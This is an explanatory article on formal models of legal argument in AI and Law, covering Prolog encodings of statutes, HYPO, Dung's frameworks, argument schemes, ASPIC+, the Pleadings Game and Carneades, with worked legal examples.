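# Formal models of legal argument in AI and Law: the Pleadings Game, Carneades, ASPIC+ and argument schemes

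## Why legal argument needed more than deductive logic

Formal models of legal argument are descriptions of legal disputes precise enough for a computer to run. Such a model represents each side's arguments, records which conflict, and determines which conclusions stand. The models come from AI and Law, a community of computer scientists and lawyers who build computational models of legal reasoning and have met since 1987 at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL). The best known include the Pleadings Game and Carneades, which Thomas Gordon developed (Carneades with co-authors), and ASPIC+, which grew out of work by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor.

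Ordinary deductive logic fits legal argument badly. In a deduction, the conclusion must hold whenever the premises hold, so adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But legal rules have exceptions, statutes can conflict, and opposing lawyers draw contrary conclusions from the same facts. Researchers in the field call such rules *defeasible*, meaning that they support a conclusion that further information can overturn. Putting both lawyers' conclusions into one classical theory creates a further problem, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement.

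### A statute as a program

Deduction can still handle much of a statute. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules for Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of statements of the form "A if B and C and so on". Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a citizen or has settled there. The matching rule has four conditions: x was born in the UK, the birth date was y, y is no earlier than the day the Act came into force, and x had a qualifying parent on y. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, Prolog works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions, looks for rules that establish each one, and prompts the user for facts that no rule supplies, such as the name of Peter's father. Sadri,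 then a student, did the translation in two months of 1983 without expert legal help. The complete Act came to about 500 rules, and some 150 of them ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

The program could handle exceptions if the statute listed them. Section 11(1) grants citizenship to a group "subject to" section 11(2), which excludes some of its members. So the rule for 11(1) has an extra condition: *not* [section 11(2) prevents x from acquiring citizenship]. Prolog treats this "not" as true when every attempt to prove the bracketed statement fails, a device called negation as failure. This is safe where the legislation spells out all the cases, but Sergot and colleagues warned that it is unsafe where some provision outside the program might apply. In law, it is hard to rule that out.

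Negation as failure already takes the program beyond pure deduction. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as a citizen unless the contrary is shown. If the parents are later identified, and neither was a citizen or settled in the country, that conclusion must be withdrawn. Reasoning in which new information can remove old conclusions is *nonmonotonic*. The drafters of the Act seem not to have considered this possibility, since they made no provision for it.

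Prolog rules of this kind cannot represent both sides of a dispute, because they cannot have negative conclusions. Nobody can write a rule which concludes that Peter is *not* a citizen, so his opponent cannot put a case of their own and can only hope that the proof of his citizenship fails. Each exception must also appear as a condition of the rule it limits, so the programmer has to decide in advance which provision gives way. The program does not define vague terms such as "good character". It treats them as satisfied and returns the qualified answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, but lawyers would argue about whether he is. Sergot and colleagues chose the British Nationality Act partly because it was new and had no case law yet, and they wrote that they had not addressed the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning".

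One way to try to represent both parties' arguments is to write rules for each side. Trevor Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot made such a proposal in 1988, and *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, illustrates it with American trade secrets law. One rule finds a breach of confidence for the plaintiff if the defendant knew that the information was confidential. Another finds for the defendant if the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations. When both conditions are true of the same case, the program returns two answers, each supported by a chain of rules that reads like one party's argument, and someone has to choose the better one. Bench-Capon and Sergot had no method for making that choice, but they hoped eventually to represent "what it is that makes a legal argument persuasive".

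### HYPO and the choice it left open

HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented at the first ICAIL in 1987, addressed the same gap by working from precedent. It also dealt with trade secrets, and it described every case by up to thirteen *dimensions*, aspects that can give a reason to decide for one party, such as how strictly the plaintiff guarded the secret or how many outsiders learned of it. HYPO ordered the precedents by the dimensions they shared with the current case and then generated an exchange in three steps. One side cites a precedent with the outcome it wants. The other side *distinguishes* that precedent by pointing to a difference that weakens the comparison, or cites a counterexample. The first side then answers.

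In *USM*, HYPO could first argue for the defendant by citing *Automated Systems*, a precedent in which the plaintiff had also disclosed the information to outsiders and in negotiations. It could then reply for the plaintiff that USM had taken security measures, unlike the plaintiff in *Automated Systems*, and cite *Space Aero* as a counterexample. In rebuttal, it could distinguish *Space Aero* for the defendant because the information in *USM* belonged to a category that HYPO labelled "vertical knowledge", unlike the information in *Space Aero*.

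By design, HYPO did not determine which side had the better argument. It was meant for a lawyer preparing for trial, who wanted to know what to argue and what to expect in reply, and the judge would decide the case. In *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Governatori, Bench-Capon and colleagues note that rule-based programs left users to interpret cases, while HYPO left them to assess the arguments. That may be enough for a lawyer who already knows how to weigh arguments, but it does not model how a dispute is resolved.

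### The conference and its association

*A History of AI and Law in 50 papers* (Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues) describes a panel at the first International Conference on AI and Law (ICAIL), held in Boston in 1987. The panel treated rules and cases as competing approaches, and did the same with classical logic and nonmonotonic rule systems.

The International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL) runs it. Sources differ on when the association was founded. IAAIL gives 1987 on its home page and 1992 on its *Awards* page, while the history by Bench-Capon and colleagues places the inaugural meeting at the third ICAIL in 1991. The conference probably came first and the association formed around it, which would fit the purpose stated on the *Awards* page, "to provide the institutional structure to manage the conferences".

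IAAIL's pages list argumentation as one topic among many and set out no research programme for it. The *About us* page lists nine topics, including computational models of argumentation and decision making, text classification, and electronic discovery (the search for relevant documents in litigation). The call for papers in IAAIL's *ICAIL 2026* (2025) lists more than thirty topics and invites others. It gives argumentation as an example of formal models of legal reasoning and has a separate entry for extracting arguments from legal texts. IAAIL provides a place to meet, a series of proceedings published by the computing society ACM, and prizes for the best paper, the best student paper and the best innovative application. The prizes are not tied to one line of research either. According to IAAIL's *ICAIL Best Paper Awards Winners*, the best paper of 2015 presented Floris Bex's theory of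 causal stories and evidential arguments, and the best paper of 2023 was about evaluating software-assisted document review.

Work on logic and work on cases were competitors in 1987 but later came to be seen as complementary, and ICAIL's format may have mattered more to this change than any agenda. The conference has only plenary sessions, so people from each camp heard the other's talks. Bench-Capon and colleagues believe that the two camps might never have come to understand each other otherwise. They are hardly neutral, since several had attended every ICAIL, and their claim can't be tested, but it is plausible.

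### Mary's bike

In 1958, before any of these programs existed, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that, outside mathematics, an argument's validity depends on whether someone can defend it in a rational dispute, whatever its form. He concluded that logicians should look for the rules of such disputes, and that legal procedure is a good place to find them.

A dispute described by Bench-Capon and colleagues shows what a logic for legal argument must handle. Someone stole Mary's bike, and John bought it. One speaker says Mary owns the bike because she is the original owner, while the other says John owns it because he bought it. The first speaker objects that John did not buy it in good faith, since he paid only €20. The second replies that John paid €25. The first accepts this but argues that €25 is still a reason to doubt John's good faith.

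These lines contain three kinds of attack. The conclusions "John owns it" and "Mary owns it" cannot both be true, so each argument makes a *rebutting attack* on the other.

The objection about good faith is instead that the rule that buyers become owners does not apply to this purchase. It is compatible with John having bought the bike, and even with his owning it, since Mary might have given it to him afterwards. This kind of objection is an *undercutting attack*, an argument that a defeasible rule does not apply in the case at hand.

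Finally, the correction of the price is an *undermining attack* because it attacks a premise of another argument. It succeeds, but the second speaker gains nothing, because the first can rebuild the argument with the corrected figure. In the formal models, a successful attack defeats a particular argument, and the conclusion may still stand if another argument supports it.

### Dung's abstract frameworks

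Once all the attacks between arguments have been identified, we still need a way to decide which arguments win. Most later work relies on an approach from outside AI and Law. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed ignoring the content of the arguments. An *abstract argumentation framework* consists only of a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which.

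A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *defends* an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*, meaning that someone could hold that position against every objection in the framework. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains, and a framework may have several. The *grounded extension* is the most cautious position, and there is always exactly one. For a finite framework, one can compute it by starting with the empty set and repeatedly replacing the current set with the set of all arguments it defends, until nothing changes.

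Suppose the bike dispute has only two arguments, A ("Mary owns it") and B ("John owns it"), which attack each other. The empty set attacks nothing, so it cannot defend either argument. The procedure therefore adds nothing to it, and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}, because each argument attacks its only attacker. Either speaker can hold their position without contradicting themselves, and a cautious judge has no ground for siding with either.

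We now add C, "John did not buy in good faith", which attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the empty set defends it and C enters at the first step. At the second step C defends A, because C attacks B, A's only attacker. The grounded extension is now {A, C}, which is also the only preferred extension, so C has *reinstated* A.

The dialogue continues with D, the correction that John paid €25, which attacks C because C relied on a price of €20. Adding D shrinks the grounded extension to {D}. The preferred extensions are now {A, D} and {B, D}, so ownership is undecided again. The next argument, E, is that even a price of €25 casts doubt on John's good faith. E attacks B and nothing attacks E, so the grounded extension becomes {A, D, E}. Mary therefore owns the bike, even though C, the argument that first restored her claim, is defeated.

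Dung showed in *On the Acceptability of Arguments and Its Fundamental Role in Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, an earlier version of the work, that logic programming and nonmonotonic reasoning are both forms of argumentation. On that reading, the nationality rule for section 11(1) yields an argument for citizenship, and a proof that section 11(2) prevents citizenship is an attack on that argument.

Because the framework reduces arguments to letters, it doesn't show whether C undercuts B or rebuts it, why A and B attack each other, or whether one of them is stronger. The attacks have to come from outside the framework, and ASPIC+ derives them from formal rules. An empty grounded extension is also of little use to a court that must give judgment anyway, so the law then falls back on the burden of proof.

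### Argument schemes

Dung's definitions also take the arguments as given. For the patterns that people actually use, AI and Law turned to the philosopher Douglas Walton, whose work two journal articles introduced to the field in 2003. An *argument scheme* is a common pattern of defeasible reasoning, and it comes with *critical questions*, which are standard ways of challenging an argument that follows the pattern. The usual example is the appeal to expert opinion. Its premises are that a source is an expert in some domain, that the source asserts a certain proposition, and that the proposition belongs to the domain. The conclusion is that one may plausibly take the proposition to be true. No deductive logic would license that step, because experts are sometimes wrong. There are six critical questions:

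1. How credible is the source as an expert?
2. Is the source an expert in *this* domain?
3. What did the source actually assert, and does it imply the proposition?
4. Is the source personally trustworthy?
5. Does the proposition agree with what other experts assert?
6. Does the assertion rest on evidence?

Suppose Mary's side backs argument E with a bicycle dealer, who testifies that €25 is far below the going price for such a bike. If the dealer has only ever sold racing bikes, and Mary's is an old city bike, the second question has a bad answer. Bench-Capon and colleagues class this kind of objection as an undercutting attack. It could perhaps also count as an undermining attack, since the scheme's premises include expertise in the domain, so the label depends on how the scheme is written. If a second dealer testifies that €25 is quite normal, the fifth question has a bad answer, which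 points to a rebutting attack.

The two dealers' arguments then attack each other. If nothing else separates them, the grounded extension of the whole dispute falls back to {D}, which settles the price but not the ownership. To settle the ownership, the model needs a way to represent that one dealer's word counts for more than the other's.

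## How Prakken and Sartor's logic and ASPIC+ decide between conflicting arguments

Logics for legal argument usually represent the greater weight of one dealer's word as a *priority*, a statement that one rule or argument is stronger than another. But lawyers disagree about priorities too. A later statute normally takes priority over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one, so when an old specific rule conflicts with a new general rule, the two principles favor different rules.

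Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor designed a logic in which the parties can argue about priorities just as they argue about anything else. They presented a forerunner at the fifth ICAIL in 1995. *A Dialectical Model of Assessing Conflicting Arguments in Legal Reasoning* (Prakken and Sartor 1996) describes the system with legal examples, and a more technical version followed in 1997.

### Two kinds of negation

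The rules resemble those of the British Nationality Act program, but they allow two kinds of "not". *Weak negation* is Prolog's negation as failure, which needs only a lack of proof to the contrary. *Explicit negation* asserts that something is false, and this needs its own support. It allows a rule with the conclusion that Peter is *not* a citizen, so his opponent can now argue against his citizenship.

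An argument is a chain of rules. Each condition of a rule must be the conclusion of an earlier rule in the chain, except for conditions under weak negation, which are assumed to hold. A fact is a rule without conditions. Two arguments can conflict in two ways. First, the conclusion of one may contradict an assumption of the other. For example, an argument that a sale is valid may rest on the assumption that the buyer is not a minor, and another argument may show that the buyer is fifteen. This attack always succeeds, because the assumption holds only in the absence of contrary evidence. Second, the two arguments may have opposite conclusions. In that case, the argument whose conflicting rule has priority defeats the other. If neither rule has priority, each argument defeats the other. An argument *strictly defeats* another if it defeats it and is not defeated by it.

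### The protected villa

Prakken (1998), in *Formalizing Practical Argumentation Lecture 2*, discusses a dispute over whether a villa may legally be modified. A rule for artistic buildings (*Protection*) forbids modifying a protected building. A town-planning rule (*Planning*) allows modifying a building that needs restructuring. The villa is protected and needs restructuring, so there is an argument for each side.

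Two further rules set priorities. Under *Art First*, rules that protect artistic buildings outrank town-planning rules, so *Protection* outranks *Planning*. Under *Later First*, later rules outrank earlier ones, so *Planning*, the later rule, outranks *Protection*. These conclusions contradict each other because the logic treats priority as asymmetric, meaning that two rules cannot each outrank the other. The last premise is that *Art First* outranks *Later First*.

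The computation follows the same steps as the grounded extension, except that the list of priorities grows along with the set of accepted arguments:

1. At the start there are no accepted arguments and no priorities. The undisputed facts come in first, and so does the premise that *Art First* outranks *Later First*. That premise is now an established priority.
2. With this priority in place, the argument from *Later First* can no longer defeat the argument from *Art First*. The latter comes in, and its conclusion, that *Protection* outranks *Planning*, becomes the second priority.
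3. The argument from *Planning* can now no longer defeat the argument from *Protection*. The conclusion that nobody may modify the villa comes in.
4. A fourth round adds nothing, so the computation stops.

The argument for modification is *overruled* because an accepted argument defeats it. Without the last premise, *Art First* and *Later First* block each other in the second round, and neither *Protection* nor *Planning* gains priority over the other. Both arguments about the villa are then *defensible*, which means neither justified nor overruled. A party could also challenge the last premise with a rule about how to rank principles of priority. There is no fixed top level of priority rules, so the dispute ends when a party runs out of arguments.

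A priority may also hold in only one case. In *Computational Argumentation*, Prakken's course reader (2025), two people argue about whether newspapers may report on a cabinet minister's illness. One relies on the principle that publishing private information requires the person's consent, and the other on the principle that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. Each accepts the other's principle. The first speaker then argues that this illness will probably not affect the minister's work and that privacy has priority in such cases. A fixed ranking of the two principles could not express that argument.

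### Proof as a game

The rounds above settle every argument at once. To test a single argument, Prakken and Sartor use a game between a proponent and an opponent. *Formalizing Practical Argumentation Lecture 3* (Prakken, 1998) defines the game in its simplest form, without priorities. The proponent opens with the argument under test, and the players then take turns putting forward arguments. Each argument from the opponent must defeat the proponent's last one. Each reply from the proponent must *strictly* defeat the opponent's last argument, and the proponent may not repeat a move. A player who cannot move loses. The tested argument is provably justified if the proponent has a winning strategy, a way to win whatever the opponent replies.

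Working back from the end of a game shows why a winning strategy makes the opening argument justified. When the proponent wins, the opponent has no reply left, so nothing defeats the proponent's final argument, and it would be accepted in the first round of the computation. This argument strictly defeats the opponent's previous move. If the proponent has such an answer to every possible reply, accepted arguments also defend the proponent's previous argument, which is then accepted in a later round. Repeating this step leads back to the opening argument. Prakken reports that the method is sound in general, so any argument with a winning strategy is justified. It is also complete, so that every justified argument has a winning strategy, if each argument has only finitely many defeaters.

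The proponent has the harder task, because a standoff is enough for the opponent. Suppose the only arguments are that Mary owns the bike and that John owns it, with no priority between them. Whichever argument the proponent opens with, the opponent wins by replying with the other. This result matches the grounded extension, which is empty here.

Once priorities are added, the game also needs a rule for which of them count when judging a move. The opponent's moves need only succeed when no priorities are counted. The proponent may use only priorities that the proponent's own move establishes, either to make that move a strict defeat or to strengthen the proponent's previous argument. In a version of the villa dispute, the proponent opens with the ban on modifying monuments, and the opponent replies that the building needs restructuring. The proponent then argues that protection rules outrank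 planning rules. When the opponent invokes the priority of later rules, the proponent replies that the principle favouring protection prevails because it is more specific than the principle about later rules, and the opponent has no further move.

Both players draw on a fixed stock of information, so the game is a way of computing what follows from it. In his overview of the same lectures, *Formalizing Practical Argumentation* (1998), Prakken distinguishes this from the procedural side of a dispute, where parties add new information or withdraw what they said.

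### What ASPIC+ adds

By 2000 several systems of this sort existed, with different languages and notions of attack. ASPIC, a European project that ran from 2004 to 2007, tried to consolidate them, and Amgoud, Bodenstaff and colleagues (2006) wrote its report on a general argumentation system. Prakken, who co-wrote the report, generalised that system in 2010 as ASPIC+, and he and Sanjay Modgil extended it in 2013. ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying systems. Its users choose the logical language, premises and rules, and ASPIC+ determines which arguments exist and which of them defeat others.

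In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken (2013) distinguish two kinds of premises and two kinds of rules. *Axioms* are certain, so nobody can attack them, while *ordinary premises* are open to attack. The arrow → marks a *strict rule*, which guarantees its conclusion if its conditions hold, and ⇒ marks a *defeasible rule*. Users can also name a defeasible rule in the logical language, so an argument can conclude "rule d does not apply here".

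Arguments are trees. Any premise is an argument with itself as the conclusion. A rule combines arguments for all its conditions into a larger argument for the rule's conclusion. The smaller arguments inside the larger one are its *subarguments*, and an attack on any of them is also an attack on the whole.

Of the three kinds of attack, undermining works only against ordinary premises, and rebutting and undercutting work only against defeasible rules, so nobody can directly attack the conclusion of a strict rule. Suppose an argument uses a strict rule to conclude that a man was in London because he was in Holland Park, and Holland Park is in London. An opponent cannot accept both premises and deny the conclusion, so they have to deny that he was in the park.

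Preferences then determine which attacks become defeats. An undermining or rebutting attack fails if the subargument under attack is strictly preferred to the attacker, and succeeds otherwise. An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of preferences, since there is no rival conclusion to weigh. The arguments and the defeat relation form a Dung framework, and Dung's definitions determine which arguments can be accepted together.

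Users must also choose how to derive a ranking of whole arguments from the ranking of rules and premises. The *last-link* principle compares the last defeasible rules in the two arguments, much as Prakken and Sartor compared the clashing rules. The *weakest-link* principle compares the weakest elements of each argument. Suppose the only evidence that the villa is protected is a faded document, and inferences from faded documents rank below both *Protection* and *Planning*. *Protection* still wins under last-link, but *Planning* wins under weakest-link because the argument that uses *Protection* is only as strong as its inference from the document. Last-link seems better for law, where courts usually establish the facts first and then decide which rule prevails.

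Modgil and Prakken argue that defeasible rules are needed. One alternative is to make every rule strict and add a premise such as "this purchase is normal", which opponents could then attack. They reply that such translations are prone to counterintuitive results, and that people do jump to conclusions and then argue about the exceptions. One cause of these results is that deductive rules also work backwards. If a normal purchase guarantees ownership, and John bought the bike but isn't the owner, it follows that the purchase was abnormal, even if nobody has said anything about how it went.

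### The bike dispute in ASPIC+

The dispute over Mary's bike, an example from Bench-Capon and colleagues, translates into ASPIC+ with the undisputed facts as axioms and the two prices as ordinary premises.

| Label | Content | Type |
|---|---|---|
| original | Mary is the original owner | axiom |
| bought | John bought the bike | axiom |
| p20 | John paid €20 | ordinary premise |
| p25 | John paid €25 | ordinary premise |
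| d1 | original ⇒ Mary owns the bike | defeasible rule |
| d2 | bought ⇒ John owns the bike | defeasible rule |
| d3 | p20 ⇒ John bought in bad faith | defeasible rule |
| d4 | p25 ⇒ John bought in bad faith | defeasible rule |
| d5 | John bought in bad faith ⇒ d2 does not apply | defeasible rule |
| s1 | Mary owns the bike → John does not; John owns the bike → Mary does not | strict rules |
| s2 | p20 → not p25; p25 → not p20 | strict rules |

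We prefer p25 to p20, since the first speaker conceded the correction, and rank nothing else.

Each price undermines the other through s2. Because p25 is strictly preferred to p20, its attack on p20 succeeds and the reverse attack fails. Every argument that starts from €20 is therefore defeated, including the one that used d3 and d5 to undercut John's claim.

The argument from €25 through d4 and d5 reaches the same conclusion, that d2 does not apply, and nothing defeats it. It enters the grounded extension in the first round, along with the axioms and p25. The two ownership arguments rebut each other through s1, and both attacks succeed because there is no preference between d1 and d2. But the argument from €25 undercuts John's argument and so defends Mary's, which enters in the second round. The grounded extension supports the conclusions that John paid €25, that he bought in bad faith and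 that Mary owns the bike.

Without the preference between the prices, the arguments for the two prices defeat each other, and only the axioms survive in the grounded extension. Ownership is therefore undecided, even though both prices suggest bad faith. There are two preferred extensions, one for each price, and Mary owns the bike in both. Prakken calls bad faith here a *floating conclusion* because every preferred extension supports it, but by a different argument. A judge who does not care exactly what John paid would presumably prefer this result to leaving ownership undecided.

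The same approach applies to the two dealers. If the inference from €25 to bad faith depends on the first dealer's testimony that this is far below the going price, the second dealer's testimony rebuts it. Preferring the first dealer restores Mary's claim. In the basic version of ASPIC+, however, that preference is an input. ASPIC+ took the idea of priorities from systems like Prakken and Sartor's, but its basic definitions don't include arguments about those priorities.

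### Married bachelors

Anyone free to choose the rules can also choose them badly. In 2007 Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud illustrated this with the example of a man, also called John, who wears what looks like a wedding ring and often stays out late with his friends. One defeasible rule lets us infer from the ring that he is married, and another lets us infer from the late nights that he is a bachelor. Two strict rules state that a married man has a wife and that a bachelor does not.

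Suppose attacks arise only between the final conclusions, "John has a wife" and "John does not have a wife". The arguments for these conclusions defeat each other. Nothing attacks the shorter arguments inside them, so the grounded extension supports both "John is married" and "John is a bachelor".

Caminada and Amgoud proposed requirements that rule this out. *Direct consistency* means that an extension never supports both a statement and its negation. John's case meets this requirement, since "married" and "bachelor" are not formally each other's negations. *Closure* means that an extension's conclusions include everything that follows from them by strict rules. John's case fails this requirement because "John has a wife" is missing. *Indirect consistency* means that the conclusions remain consistent after adding everything that follows from them by strict rules, and John's case fails this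 requirement too.

The ban on attacking strict conclusions, alone, removes the attack between the two final conclusions, so all the arguments stand and John both has and does not have a wife. ASPIC+ therefore also needs the strict rules to be *closed under transposition*, which means that every strict rule must come with its contrapositive. If being married implies having a wife, then not having a wife must imply not being married. The argument that John is a bachelor then extends to "he has no wife" and on to "he is not married", which rebuts the defeasible conclusion from the ring. The argument from the ring extends in the same way to "he is not a bachelor". If neither argument is preferred, the grounded extension keeps only the facts about the ring and the late nights. There are two preferred extensions, one in which John is married and one in which he is a bachelor, and each is consistent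 and closed under the strict rules.

The axioms must also be consistent with one another under the strict rules, since otherwise no argument can attack the contradiction. Finally, the ranking of arguments must be "reasonable", which means, among other things, that adding strict steps does not make an argument weaker. If we always preferred shorter arguments, the attacks on "John is married" and "John is a bachelor" would both fail, because each is longer than its target, and we would again accept two contradictory conclusions. Modgil and Prakken, in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, give this kind of danger as a reason for studying preferences together with the structure of arguments, which work on abstract frameworks had ignored when adding preferences.

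### Amgoud's criticisms and later revisions

Amgoud, who had also worked on the original ASPIC report, criticized its successor in a 2012 paper, *Five Weaknesses of ASPIC+*. Prakken and Modgil replied the same year with *Clarifying Some Misconceptions on the ASPIC+ Framework*. The dispute was partly about what the rules in ASPIC+ are. If "buyers become owners" is information about the world, one would expect it to be a formula of the logical language, with a logic governing what follows from it, but ASPIC+ keeps its rules outside the language. Prakken and Modgil regard them as inference rules, which license steps between formulas and are not formulas themselves. Their later tutorial repeats the point and allows such rules to be as general as a law of logic or as specific as "birds fly".

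That answer is coherent, and it also explains why ASPIC+ can return inconsistent conclusions without contradicting its theorems, which cover only rules and rankings that meet the conditions. But it leaves a lot to the person who builds the model. Someone translating a statute has no particular reason to think of transposition, though software could add the reversed rules automatically.

One obvious choice of strict rules is all of classical logic. In *Abstracts*, Prakken describes a reconstruction of *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American case about who owned a valuable baseball, that takes its strict rules from first-order logic and uses defeasible rules for argument schemes. But a contradiction entails everything in classical logic, which can cause trouble even when no single argument contradicts itself. In the example of the two dealers, combining their opposite testimony gives an argument for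 any statement, such as that it did not rain on the day of the sale. If a witness testifies that it did rain, this absurd argument attacks the testimony. On the grounded reading neither dealer prevails, so no accepted argument defeats the absurd one. Unless the witness ranks higher, the testimony about rain is therefore not accepted, even though the dealers disagree only about bicycle prices.

Diana Grooters and Prakken addressed this in 2016 with a variant called ASPIC⋆. It forbids applying strict rules to an inconsistent set of statements, which blocks the combination of the two dealers. It also forbids chaining strict rules, since a chain could otherwise reach the same absurd conclusion in several harmless-looking steps. The August 2025 edition of Prakken's course reader added formal definitions of this variant. This changed the exposition more than the theory, and the main framework is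 still essentially that of 2013.

Other revisions were smaller or concerned special problems. Prakken's page at Utrecht University lists a four-page correction to the 2013 account, published in 2018, a 2016 paper reconsidering the consistency and closure requirements, and a 2019 ICAIL paper on *accrual*, where several reasons that are too weak individually may prevail together. A lottery shows why closure is questionable. If there are a thousand tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but closure would then require believing that they all will.

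## How the Pleadings Game and Carneades model procedure and burden of proof

Prakken and Sartor's proof game takes its rules and facts as given. In a lawsuit, the parties supply them by making claims and by conceding or disputing the other side's claims. Thomas Gordon modelled this exchange in the Pleadings Game, which he presented at ICAIL in 1993. His later system Carneades also represents who must prove what, and how convincingly.

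### Finding the issues for trial

Pleading is the stage of a civil suit in which the parties set out their claims and answers before the trial. *The Pleadings Game* (Gordon 1993) models this stage as a game for two people, with a computer as referee. The aim is to identify what the court will have to decide, so a game can succeed without a winner. Gordon followed the old common-law practice of using pleading to reduce the issues to a minimum. He adapted his rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy's theory of rational legal discussion, rather than from those of an actual court. For example, players may not contradict themselves, and anyone who accepts a legal rule must accept it in every case that meets its conditions.

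The playing board is the *record*, which contains the plaintiff's main claim, the rules and facts in play, and three lists for each player: statements that are still open, those the opponent has conceded, and those the opponent has denied. A player can concede a statement, deny it, declare a rule, or defend a position with an argument. Defending includes rebutting the opponent's argument and defeating a rebuttal. When a player declares a rule, the opponent can deny that it has legal authority.

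In the Pleadings Game, a player who denies a claim is only demanding proof of it. A defendant who denies that ships are goods has not claimed that they aren't, and may later accept an argument that they are. But players cannot retract their own claims, and the program also commits them to some of the consequences of those claims. It works these out with a weak logic because a stronger one would make the computation intractable.

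Each statement may receive only one reply, so a player with several possible counterarguments has to pick the best. Players must answer every open statement that is *relevant*, meaning that it concerns a claim still at issue. The game ends when every relevant statement has been answered, and either player can end it by conceding or denying whatever is left. If no issues remain, the plaintiff wins if the main claim follows from what the players have agreed; otherwise the defendant wins. The winner is entitled to judgment without a trial. If issues remain, the game is a draw and those issues go to court.

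### The dispute over the tanker

In Gordon's example, Smith and Jones each lent Miller money to buy an oil tanker, with the ship as security for both loans. Miller has defaulted, and the lenders disagree about who gets paid first. The answer depends partly on whether Smith *perfected* his security interest, which roughly means taking the steps that make it effective.

Smith says he did. He cites the Uniform Commercial Code, a model code that American states have adopted, under which a lender can perfect an interest in goods by taking possession of them. Jones asks why a ship should count as goods and demands proof of possession. Smith answers that movable things are goods. Jones then argues that, under the Ship Mortgage Act, only filing a financing statement perfects an interest in a ship. Smith replies that he has filed one, that the Act does not require it, and that the Code would prevail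 anyway because it is newer. Jones objects that the Act is federal law, which takes precedence even over newer state law.

The exchange leaves these issues:

- Factual: does Smith possess the ship, and did he file a financing statement?
- Legal: are ships goods under the Code, and does the Ship Mortgage Act require filing?
- Priority: does the Act outrank the Code? This may raise the further issue of whether a law's rank matters more than its date.

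When Gordon ran a version of this dispute on the program, the game also ended in a draw, but none of its six issues concerned priority. In that version, Smith's own rule about newer laws had an exception for laws of higher authority, so he conceded the point when Jones raised it. The six issues were the main claim, possession, filing, whether the ship was goods, and whether two of the declared rules had legal authority. The issues that go to trial therefore depend on how the parties choose to plead, as well as on the law and the facts.

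Gordon tested the program on examples from Article Nine of the Code, which covers secured loans. In *Foundations of Argumentation Technology*, he later identified a weakness in the program's logic, which always preferred the more specific of two conflicting rules, even if the more general one came from a higher authority. The game also had no proof standards. It could send the question of possession to trial but could not represent how strong Smith's evidence had to be or who would lose if the judge remained unsure.

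Gordon next developed Zeno for public debates on the web, and it did include proof standards. Several German cities piloted it, but ordinary citizens could not manage the notation for the relative strength of arguments, and later versions dropped the notation.

### Two burdens of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for at least two things. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring some evidence on an issue. A party who fails to do so loses the issue without further inquiry. The *burden of persuasion* is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the decision-maker unconvinced at the end.

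Prakken and Sartor explain in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* that in civil cases the burdens of production and persuasion usually fall on the same party. A plaintiff who wants to enforce a contract has both burdens for the offer and its acceptance. A defendant who pleads an exception, such as having been insane when accepting, has both burdens for the insanity. In criminal cases the burdens can fall on different parties. The accused must produce some evidence of self-defence, but the prosecution must then persuade the court that the accused did not act in self-defence.

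Prakken and Sartor also distinguish a *tactical burden*, which no law assigns. It falls on the party who would probably lose if the trial stopped now, and who would therefore be wise to produce more evidence. This burden can shift between the parties many times during a trial, whereas the burden of production disappears once a party has met it.

### How Carneades evaluates a claim

In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) argue that evaluating an argument requires knowing what the parties have said about each premise. Under Dutch civil law, for example, a plaintiff who claims that there was an offer and an acceptance must bring evidence for both, even if the defendant says nothing. Once the plaintiff has done so, the court must accept the claims if the defendant stays silent.

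An argument in Carneades is for or against a statement, and its premises come in three types. They differ in what the argument needs in order to count:

| Premise type | Before anyone questions the statement | After someone questions it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | the statement must be acceptable | the statement must be acceptable |
| Assumption | nothing | the statement must be acceptable |
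| Exception | the statement must not be acceptable | the statement must not be acceptable |

If a decision-maker has already accepted or rejected the statement, that decision replaces the test in the table.

These types also settle an old disagreement about critical questions. Some theorists held that asking such a question is enough to suspend an argument, while others held that the questioner needs evidence. Gordon and colleagues reply that it depends on the question, and they sort those for expert opinion as follows:

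- Whether the source is an expert in this domain, and what the source asserted, are ordinary premises. The party relying on the expert must support them even if nobody asks.
- Whether the expert is credible, and whether the assertion rests on evidence, are assumptions. Asking is enough to require an answer.
- Whether the expert is unreliable, and whether other experts disagree, are exceptions. The questioner must bring evidence.

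If John's side asks what the bicycle dealer's estimate of the going price is based on, the dealer's testimony stops counting until Mary's side answers. Asking whether the dealer is honest has no such effect, so John's side would have to show some dishonesty. The two questions are treated differently because it is easier to find one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there were none. This is a policy choice, and a different legal system could make it differently.

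Carneades stores the arguments in a graph that links premises to arguments and arguments to conclusions. A statement and its negation share one node, so an argument for either is an argument against the other. To find out whether a statement is acceptable, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Look up the proof standard for the statement.
2. Collect the arguments for and against the statement, and keep the *applicable* ones, those whose premises all pass the test in the table.
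3. If a premise depends on whether another statement is acceptable, run the same procedure on that statement first.
4. Check whether the applicable arguments satisfy the standard.

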